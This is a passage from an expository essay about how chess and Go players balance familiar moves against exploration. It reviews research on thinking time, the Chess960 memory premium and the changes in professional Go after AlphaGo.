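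### Varied experience and deliberate trial

Even if variety helps, it can come from sources other than exploration. A player can get varied experience without trying to learn anything, because her opponents choose half the moves or because she is bored with her usual opening. She can also learn about an opening from a book or a coach.

Study may well be a more efficient way to improve than play. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, tracked 44,213 people on Chess.com. They spent more than 90 per cent of their time playing games, but activities resembling deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per unit of time. This correlation may not be causal, since people who choose to study may be more determined to improve.

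These chess studies didn't assign openings at random, so they don't establish whether variety causes improvement. To test this, researchers could randomly assign some players to change openings often and others to keep to a few. Cohen and Teodorescu ran a similar experiment with their game of hidden treasures, and the result favoured repetition, but their players were exploring far too much to begin with.

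### When players stop to think

A player who is unsure about a move can often learn more by calculating than by trying it. Schut and colleagues found that people who spent more time planning their moves improved more. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used 12.49 million Lichess games from 2019 to study whether people think longest when thinking helps most.

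For each position, they found the moves Stockfish chose after a very shallow search and after a deep one, then used the deep search to judge both moves. If the shallow search's move gives a player a 45 per cent chance of winning and the deep search's move gives her 60 per cent, the benefit of thinking is 0.15. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer when the benefit was greater. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds.

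Thinking longer, like trying a new defence, is worth the time only if it might change a player's decision. She can't know beforehand how much it will help, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit she could expect. This expected benefit is high when several moves look about equally good and her first impressions of them are unreliable. It predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer when they had more reason to doubt their quick choice, even where deeper search would only have confirmed it.

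Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to its benefit at every time limit, although Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. To check that the result did not arise because Stockfish's quick choices resemble those of strong players, they replaced those choices with ones from a program trained to imitate weaker players, and the pattern remained.

Players may just slow down when a position looks difficult, so the findings don't show that they weigh benefits against costs. Players also didn't speed up as much as they should have when their clocks ran low, judging by how quickly low time reduced their chances of winning.

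Russek and colleagues left out the first 14 half-moves of each game to reduce the influence of prepared openings. Their study therefore mostly covers what players do once they can no longer rely on memory. It cannot show how people choose between a familiar opening and a new one.

### Professionals and an engine of similar strength

Comparing people with the best engines shows that people make mistakes, but not whether limited calculation alone causes them. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) therefore compares professionals with a deliberately weakened engine.

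They collected 106,391 moves by players rated at least 2500 in tournaments from 2014 to 2017, leaving out each player's first fifteen moves in a game. For each position, they also had Stockfish choose a move with its search limited to a depth of 12, which made it about as strong as a player rated 2700. A much stronger version of Stockfish then evaluated both moves.

The professional's move and the weakened engine's move were equally good 60 per cent of the time. Strittmatter and colleagues called the other 40 per cent deviations, and asked when they occurred and whether the professional's move was better or worse than the engine's.

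| Situation | Chance of a better move than the engine's | Chance of a worse move than the engine's |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than half a pawn | No clear change | Up 7.9 points |
| Behind by more than half a pawn | Up 3.1 points | Down 2.5 points |
| An extra hour left on the clock | Up 3.9 points | Down 2.5 points |

The first two rows compare a player with the same player in a roughly level position in the same game. All figures are in percentage points. Players also deviated more often in complex positions, but there the deviations helped almost as often as they hurt.

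Professionals who were ahead may have relaxed, or they may have chosen safer and simpler moves that the engine rated slightly lower. The second explanation resembles satisficing, since a player who is clearly winning needs only a move that keeps the win. Players who were behind beat the engine's choice more often. But when Strittmatter and colleagues measured the size of the differences, the average result was slightly worse, because the bad moves lost more than the good moves gained.

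Strength made little difference within this group, except that stronger players suffered less from time pressure. The overall pattern was similar when the researchers included players rated as low as 2000.

Professionals played worse when they thought longer. Each extra minute on a move was associated with a 1.5 percentage point increase in the chance of playing a worse move than the engine's, but only a 0.7 point increase in the chance of playing a better one. By these estimates, slower moves deviated from the engine's more often, contrary to the abstract. A later study of more than 80,000 professional moves, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), also found that faster moves tended to be better.

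Professionals choose when to think, and they think longest about the problems they find hardest, so worse moves after longer thought don't show that thinking makes moves worse. Russek and colleagues cite several studies in which both experts and novices made better moves when they had more time. Strittmatter and colleagues tried to account for difficulty using the time the strong engine needed to search each position, but a position that an engine searches quickly can still be hard for a person.

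## The pull of familiar moves in Chess960

A chess player may repeat an opening because she knows that it is good and has studied what follows, or because it is the first one that comes to mind. These reasons are hard to separate in ordinary game records, since the most popular openings are usually sound. Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces before each game, makes most of her preparation useless, so her opening moves there show how strongly familiarity alone attracts her.

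### Shuffling the pieces

Former world champion Bobby Fischer introduced Chess960 in 1996 because he thought memorised openings threatened the game. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, traces the idea to a Dutch enthusiast who proposed random starting positions in 1792.

In Chess960, the pawns start on their usual squares, but the pieces behind them stand in random order, and Black's pieces mirror White's. The two bishops must be on squares of opposite colours, and the king must be between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to place the bishops. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and the two knights can go on the five squares left in ten ways. The rooks and king must take the last three squares in the order rook, king, rook. This makes 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, including the ordinary one.

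A Chess960 player has only about a 5 per cent chance of meeting the same starting position again in her next fifty games, so there is little point in memorising openings for it. Her knowledge of ordinary chess is also a poor guide to the best first move. ChessBase's *Quantifying complexity in Chess960* describes a position in which Stockfish's main lines begin with a pawn to b4 or c4, or a knight to b3, a square no knight can reach on the first move of an ordinary game.

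### The first move of the first game

Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025), in *The Memory Premium*, studied 147,357 people playing Chess960 on Lichess for the first time, each as White in a rated game. All of them had already played at least twenty ordinary chess games on the site, and half had played more than 276, but 61 per cent lost the Chess960 game.

The researchers looked only at White's first move. They counted a move as "in memory" if the player had opened with it in at least one ordinary game on Lichess. Players had an average of 4.5 such moves, out of about twenty legal ones. Stockfish graded every legal first move in all 960 positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A move's grade in ordinary chess explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in its grades across Chess960 positions.

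Players chose a remembered move 12.1 percentage points more often than a move they had not used. Much of this gap arose because remembered moves tend to be better and more popular with everyone. When Salant and colleagues compared how often players who had used a move before chose it with how often other players did, and adjusted for the move's grade, the gap fell to 3.8 points. The gap was 4.5 points when they compared only players who faced the same starting position and remembered the same number of moves.

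They call this gap the memory premium. The average move had about a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, so the premium is 75 to 89 per cent of that rate. By contrast, a move better than 95 per cent of moves was only 3.2 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one better than 5 per cent, although the two differed by more than a pawn in value. If the estimates hold across the range, players would choose a remembered move as often as an unfamiliar one that is about 1.3 pawns better.

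Salant and colleagues checked the result by randomly swapping players' histories, so that each player's first move was compared with another player's history. In a thousand such trials, the largest premium was less than a twentieth of the real one.

Their definition of memory includes moves a player used only once, years ago, and may have forgotten. When they required more frequent or more recent use, the premium rose to between 8.4 and 27 points. The definition also leaves out moves she played in a club or on another site. Both errors probably lead them to underestimate the premium.

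### Where the premium is largest

| Group | Memory premium (points) | Average choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players with fewer ordinary games than the median | 6.5 | 5.1% |
| Players with more ordinary games than the median | 3.2 | 5.1% |
| Players rated below the median | 4.4 | 5.1% |
| Players rated above the median | 4.7 | 5.1% |
| Moves within 20 centipawns of the best | 6.4 | 9.4% |
| All other moves | 3.6 | 3.4% |

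The premium for familiar moves was about twice as large for less experienced players as for more experienced ones, but it was almost the same for strong and weak players. Salant and colleagues note that the premium was larger for good moves than for bad ones. However, players also chose good moves far more often, and as a share of the average rate at which players chose each kind of move, the premium was larger for bad moves (about 107 per cent) than for good ones (69 per cent).

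The premium also varied greatly from move to move. It was about 35 points for moving the e-pawn two squares, the most popular first move in ordinary chess, and 1 point for moving the a-pawn one square. The 35-point estimate relies on the few players who had never opened with the e-pawn.

Salant and colleagues followed 16,731 people through their first fifty games of Chess960 with White to see whether the premium lasts. It fell quickly, then levelled off at about 2.5 points after around 25 games.

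These players relied most on familiar moves in their first games, when they had the most time left to benefit from trying others. People in laboratory studies, by contrast, often favoured options they had never tried. The difference may arise because first-time players can't tell which unfamiliar moves are reasonable. Abir and colleagues' card players also avoided the option they knew less about when they knew very little about either.

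### Memory or taste

The premium could reflect a player's style rather than her memory of earlier games. A player who enjoys attacking with her f-pawn may push it in both ordinary chess and Chess960 without recalling any earlier game. Salant and colleagues adjusted for players' strength and experience, but not for their style.

They argue that the premium comes from memory, because it varies as recall does in psychological experiments. It was larger for moves that a player had used more often or more recently. It also grew by about 0.28 points for each piece on its usual square, as expected if familiar sights help people remember. But these patterns could also arise because players more often use the moves they like, and because experience of ordinary chess is more relevant when the position looks ordinary.

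The players' second games with White provide better evidence, because the starting position of the first was random. The premium in the second game was 0.22 points larger for each piece that had stood on its usual square in the first. Salant and colleagues explain that a strange first game stands out in memory and interferes with recalling ordinary ones. A fixed taste for certain moves could not produce this result, but learning could, if players who began with a very strange position learned from it that their usual moves might not work.

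The premium in the second game was also 3.9 points among people who had played ordinary chess in between, but 2.7 among those who had not. This comparison is weaker, because players chose whether to go back to ordinary chess.

Salant and colleagues also studied 41,990 cases in which a player who had already started Chess960 used a move in ordinary chess for the first time. Her chance of choosing that move in Chess960 rose by about 0.3 points immediately afterwards. A second method compared this rise with the change over the same period for moves she still had not used in ordinary chess, and gave increases of 0.2 to 0.4 points.

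These estimates are about a tenth of the main premium, for two reasons. The moves entered memory after about sixteen games of Chess960 on average, when the premium had already roughly halved. They had also been used only once, which leaves a weak memory, whereas players had used the remembered moves in the main analysis 111 times on average. Half of those moves had been used five times or fewer, but the difference is still large. When the researchers limited their main method to the sixteenth and seventeenth games and to moves used once, they got 0.43 points, close to the other estimates.

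The before-and-after comparisons rule out a taste that never changes, but not a new interest, since a player who has just watched a video about an opening may start using its first move in both kinds of chess at once. They also test only the effect of a first use. The evidence for the much larger effect of a habit built up over hundreds of games comes mostly from comparisons between players.

### How a player ends up with a remembered move

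Several ways of choosing would produce a memory premium. Salant and colleagues describe four main ones:

- A player compares all the moves but thinks the remembered ones are better than they are.
- She judges every move correctly on average, but dislikes risk and is less sure about unfamiliar moves.
- She picks the best of the few moves she considers, and most of these are ones she remembers.
- She satisfices, starting with the moves she remembers.

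To tell the four players apart, suppose each remembers moves A, B and C, worth 10, 20 and 30 centipawns, and has never used move D, worth 40. The first overrates remembered moves by 15. The second subtracts 20 from D's value because she is unsure about it. The third considers only A, B and C. The fourth considers A first and plays the first move she finds worth at least 5. The table shows what each plays, and what she would play if D were better or if a trusted coach told her exactly what D was worth.

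| Way of choosing | D is worth 40 | D is worth 60 | D is worth 40 and she is told so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates remembered moves | C | D | C |
| Dislikes uncertainty | C | D | D |
| Considers only remembered moves | C | C | D |
| Satisfices, remembered moves first | A | A | A |

All four play a remembered move in the first case, so a premium alone can't show which method people use. Game records can help with the second case, because the quality of unfamiliar moves varies by starting position. The third requires an experiment. Real players also make errors and may mix methods, for example by checking whether a remembered move is good enough and comparing all the others only if it isn't.

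Salant and colleagues added a laboratory experiment in a revised version of the paper and concluded that people use memory to pick out the options that deserve careful thought. This favours the last two methods over the first two, but it doesn't show whether people then compare these options or stop at the first good enough one. The study is still a working paper, according to Spenkuch's website, and nobody seems to have published a reply.

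Simon's theory left open the order in which people examine their options. If the conclusion is right, it helps to fill that gap, because the Chess960 players seem to have started with moves they had played before.

### Unfamiliar or difficult

A starting position can be unfamiliar without being difficult. Barthelemy measured difficulty by how hard it is to tell the best move from the second best. If the best is Δ centipawns better, he assumes that a strong player picks it over the second best with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/10)). The difficulty of that choice is

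log₂(1 + e^(−Δ/10)) bits,

which is 1 bit when the two moves are equally good, 0.45 when they differ by 10 centipawns, and 0.07 when they differ by 30. Barthelemy let Stockfish play the first ten moves for each side and added up the difficulty of the twenty choices.

The totals ranged from 2.6 bits for the easiest starting position to 17.2 for the hardest, and ordinary chess was close to the average. Since Chess960 positions are no harder on average than the standard one, first-time players probably struggled because the positions were new to them or because their opponents had played Chess960 before.

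Barthelemy found that people think longer in games that score higher on his measure, which suggests that it reflects some real difficulty. But it rates a choice between two equally good moves as the hardest of all, although a player loses nothing by picking either and a satisficer would find the choice easy.

The scores of individual positions are also uncertain. Barthelemy calculated them with a fairly shallow Stockfish search, and some changed considerably when he searched more deeply. White's advantage in one position fell from 0.81 pawns to about 0.5. The overall averages were more stable.

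Salant and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each position was, but not how difficult it was. Measuring both could show whether people rely on memory when a position is difficult, or mainly when it looks like one they know.

### Is the habit a mistake?

Choosing a familiar but worse move can be reasonable, because working out a better one takes effort. If a player needed five minutes to find a good first move in each starting position, she would need 80 hours to cover all 960. Salant and colleagues therefore asked how well she would do by relying on memory instead.

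They found that a player who picked a remembered move at random would do better, on average, than one who picked any legal move at random. The advantage was larger when more pieces stood on their usual squares. A player who always found the best of her remembered moves would do almost as well as one who always found the best move available, except in the least familiar positions. About a tenth of the 960 positions have no piece on its usual square.

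Real players' moves were much better than the average legal move but clearly worse than the best one. Their remembered moves were better than their unfamiliar ones, except in the least familiar positions, where the unfamiliar ones were better. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared choices by the same player in the same starting position, so the pattern isn't simply due to better players relying on memory more.

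The losses are also small. A first move that is 30 centipawns better raises White's chance of winning by only about one percentage point, and a player who spends a minute looking for it has less time for the rest of the game. A familiar move may also be worth more to her than the engine's evaluation suggests, because she may handle the positions that follow it better than unfamiliar ones.

Trying an unfamiliar first move is also worth less in Chess960 than in ordinary chess, because a player will rarely face the same starting position again. She can still learn general lessons, such as how to bring out a knight that starts in the corner. The premium fell over the first 25 games, which suggests that players do learn such lessons.

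So relying on memory is usually a reasonable shortcut. The players' mistake was hardly adjusting it to the position. The premium shrank by only 0.28 points for each piece out of place, so it would still be nearly 4 points with every piece on an unusual square. In those positions, players would have the most to gain from looking beyond the moves they remembered.

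## Professional Go after programs surpassed people

First-time Chess960 players usually lost little by opening with a familiar move. A whole profession can also settle into familiar moves, and its members may not notice what they are missing because they all learn from the same games. Professional Go offered a rare test of this in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five.

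On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play there. Professionals had considered this kind of move bad, but *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) reports that within months they were trying early fifth-line moves themselves.

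Researchers treat the arrival of Go programs that surpassed people as a natural experiment, an outside event that suddenly changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. DeepMind chose Go because it was hard, and professionals had not asked for a program. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, but in February 2017 an update of the free program Leela gave professionals access to a program stronger than any person. Players may not consult a program during a professional game, so any improvement in their moves must come from what they learned beforehand.

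### Better moves and earlier departures

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. For each move, the program KataGo selected its own best move and estimated how often each of the two would win. Decision quality is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 52 per cent of the time and the player's 49 per cent, the player scores 97.

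They measured novelty much as Perotti and colleagues did in chess, by how early each game departed from all previously recorded games. More than half of the departures came before the tenth move. As the record grows, departures should come later, and for decades they did. After 2016 they began to come earlier, and decision quality, which had changed little in the previous 66 years, rose sharply.

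The table shows how the two changes are related. Zero is the average quality of ordinary moves before strong programs, and the values are adjusted for the player and the move number.

| | Before strong programs | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move that leaves the record | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

Before programs surpassed people, a player's novel moves, those not already in the record, were on average about 0.61 points worse than her other moves. Novel moves then improved more than the rest, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

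The novel moves explain little of the overall improvement, despite the study's title. Each game has only one, out of about sixty moves studied, so the gain of 1.11 points on novel moves accounts for about 0.02 of the average gain of about 0.61. Novelty could still be a sign that players were rethinking their play more broadly. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

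The earlier departures may also exaggerate how adventurous players became. As in chess, a new move is probably much more likely in a position that few games have reached. If Go professionals all switch from a line with a thousand earlier games to one with ten, their games will depart from recorded games sooner, even if they are all copying the same new line.

### Where play improved, and for whom

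Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied the years around the change more closely, using the program Leela Zero to judge 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. These were the first thirty moves in each of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. After that, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, and the reduction eventually reached as much as 1.3 points.

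Most of the gain came early in the game. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 points a move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.05 more over the first 180, which implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points a move after the thirtieth. Choi and colleagues suggest that people had the most to learn in the opening because they relied most on convention there, when the board is nearly empty and the possibilities are hardest to calculate. Professionals at every level improved, the weakest slightly more than the strongest.

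Younger players might have raised the average by replacing older ones, without anyone learning anything. This turnover cannot explain the main results, because both studies adjust for differences between individual players.

Better training in general is another possible cause. But Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far weaker than professionals, so extra practice against a computer was not enough. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo attracted much less interest, but these countries differ in other ways. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes an experiment with a better comparison. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new kind of program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

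The choice of judge is a more serious problem, because someone who copies one program will score well with a similar program even where both are wrong. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that such programs can misjudge certain groups of stones. However, game results do not depend on a judge. Younger players won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5 per cent in 2017–2019. After adjusting for other differences, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points and attributed about a fifth of it to better opening moves. So the moves the program prefers do seem to help people beat each other, though this accounts for only part of the younger players' success.

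### New patterns, but fewer of them

Professionals memorise standard corner sequences that leave both sides with about equal chances. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and tracked the popularity of these patterns from 2003 to 2021. The most common pattern of the later years was almost never played before strong programs arrived, and it soon made up 18.7 per cent of play.

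Players also concentrated on fewer patterns. The four most common accounted for 8 to 13 per cent of play before 2017 and as much as 37 per cent afterwards. The chance that two randomly chosen patterns from the same year would match rose from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, as if players had gone from choosing equally among 200 patterns to choosing equally among 20. The strongest players concentrated the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67 per cent of play among the top tenth of professionals, compared with 53 per cent among the bottom tenth.

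Novelty and concentration can rise together because novelty compares a game with past games, while concentration compares games from the same year with one another. If everyone abandons a hundred old patterns for the same ten new ones, both can rise. Shin and colleagues also tracked moves across the whole board, so a game can count as new when a player starts a popular corner pattern at an unusual moment.

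Beheim studied a longer period, using 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, and measured how much the mix of first and second moves changed from year to year. The change was unusually large in 2018, but in the most recent years it returned to its level before AlphaGo. Players did not develop any new family of openings comparable to those of the 1930s, when young professionals abandoned moves that had been standard for centuries.

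Programs therefore changed how professionals continue an opening more than how they begin one. Beheim also found that openings had been changing faster since the internet arrived, and that they were less varied when players formed a few large groups than when they formed many small ones. Programs may not be the only reason for the narrowing, but the popularity of corner patterns had been stable for about fourteen years before it changed abruptly.

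### Leaving more of the board unsettled

Cerioli and colleagues studied whole positions instead of openings, using professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treat each connected group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. Two points are linked more strongly when they are close together and an extra stone placed at random would change the likely control of both. Their measure, strategic tension, is high when many links are strong, so that one move can affect several unsettled parts of the board.

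Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise with early versions of Crazy Stone and similar programs. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Crazy Stone did not improve professionals' moves, although a weak program could still influence style. Another possible cause is the internet, which had already begun to speed up changes in openings. The data include only about 150 games for each four-year period, too few to determine the cause.

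Professional play has moved closer to that of the programs, but Leela Zero's games still had slightly higher tension around the middle of the game than those of recent professionals. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that people settle weak groups early because they can keep track of only a limited amount at once.

Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners fight constantly at close quarters, and tension falls steadily as amateurs improve. Cerioli and colleagues therefore conclude that general improvement cannot explain the rise in tension among professionals. This is reasonable, but it assumes that tension also falls with skill among professionals.

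Professionals still handle these positions less well than programs do. In games that were still close, they lost three or more points on 4.4 per cent of moves, compared with 2.1 per cent for a group of tournament programs. The professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate approached 15 per cent late in the game. KataGo estimated the points lost, and its estimates may favour programs that resemble it.

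### Exploration or imitation

A player may learn a move from a program at home and then play it in a tournament. The move can be new to the record of human games, and perhaps to her opponent, but not to her. Whether playing it counts as exploration depends on what she hopes to gain.

If she plays the move because the program rates it best, she is exploiting. She is also copying a program instead of an admired player. The exploration took place earlier, partly in the games the program played against itself and partly at her own computer.

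The same move can be exploration if she plays it to find out whether she can handle the positions that follow. She may also copy only an idea, such as the fifth-line move, and try it in a position she never checked.

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40 per cent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers excluded these, the remaining moves still improved after 2016, and players still departed earlier from previously recorded games. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although almost every game had departed from the record by move 21. Replies also improved when the opponent had just played a move other than KataGo's choice, so a memorised sequence would no longer have applied.

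They then had the program play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the record, as if they had been played just before 2016. If professionals had been copying these sequences, many of their novelties should no longer have counted as new, but the trend hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that memorising explains everything, but they are weaker evidence against copying more broadly, because a player could have taken a move from another program or played KataGo's second choice. The added moves are also equivalent to only 10,000 games of sixty moves, a small part of what professionals could have seen while studying.

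Choi and colleagues' study of move quality provides some evidence of direct copying. After February 2017, the rate of matching the program's first choice rose 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones, while the rate of matching any of its top five choices rose only 1.8 points more. Better general judgement alone might have shifted younger players towards all the good options, but they shifted mainly towards the program's first choice. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, said he studied the program's suggestions and used the program to predict his opponents' early moves.

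Novel moves now reduce a player's winning chances by less than they used to, which also suggests that players explore less at the board. Suppose a player has ten new ideas for a position. Nine would each lower her chance of winning by 1 percentage point, and one would raise it by 1. If she can't tell which one is good and tries one at random, she loses 0.8 points on average. If she can check all ten with a program first, she plays the good one and gains 1. She will probably play more new moves than before and lose less by them, even if she is no more willing to take risks.

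### Had professionals explored too little?

Professionals improved so quickly that better moves must have been within their reach all along. The rules had always allowed the corner pattern that now dominates, but hardly anyone had tried it. Reliance on respected opinion may be part of the reason, as it seems to have been when professionals dropped the eighth move that Go Seigen criticised.

On the other hand, players had been finding good moves without help from programs. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study that replayed 300 years of games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Players' moves matched the program's choices more and more often, with a steep rise after 2017. Beheim notes that the programs settled on many of the openings that people already preferred. People had found most of the good openings but had missed more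 of the good moves that followed.

More experiments in tournaments would probably not have closed the gap. If one pattern wins 50 per cent of games and another wins 51 per cent, it takes about 20,000 games with each to distinguish the difference from chance, and Beheim's whole record since 1600 contains fewer than 120,000 games. Even a difference of 2.5 percentage points, about what the average early move used to lose, would take more than 3,000 games with each pattern to detect. Players could also analyse a pattern, but they relied on the same conventions that had led them to ignore the better moves. Until 2017 professionals had no easy way to check an unpopular idea, so avoiding it in an important game was often sensible.

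Professionals can easily make such checks with a program, but they now rely on the same few programs. If these all misjudge a pattern that hardly anyone plays, few professionals will try it in a game and discover the mistake.
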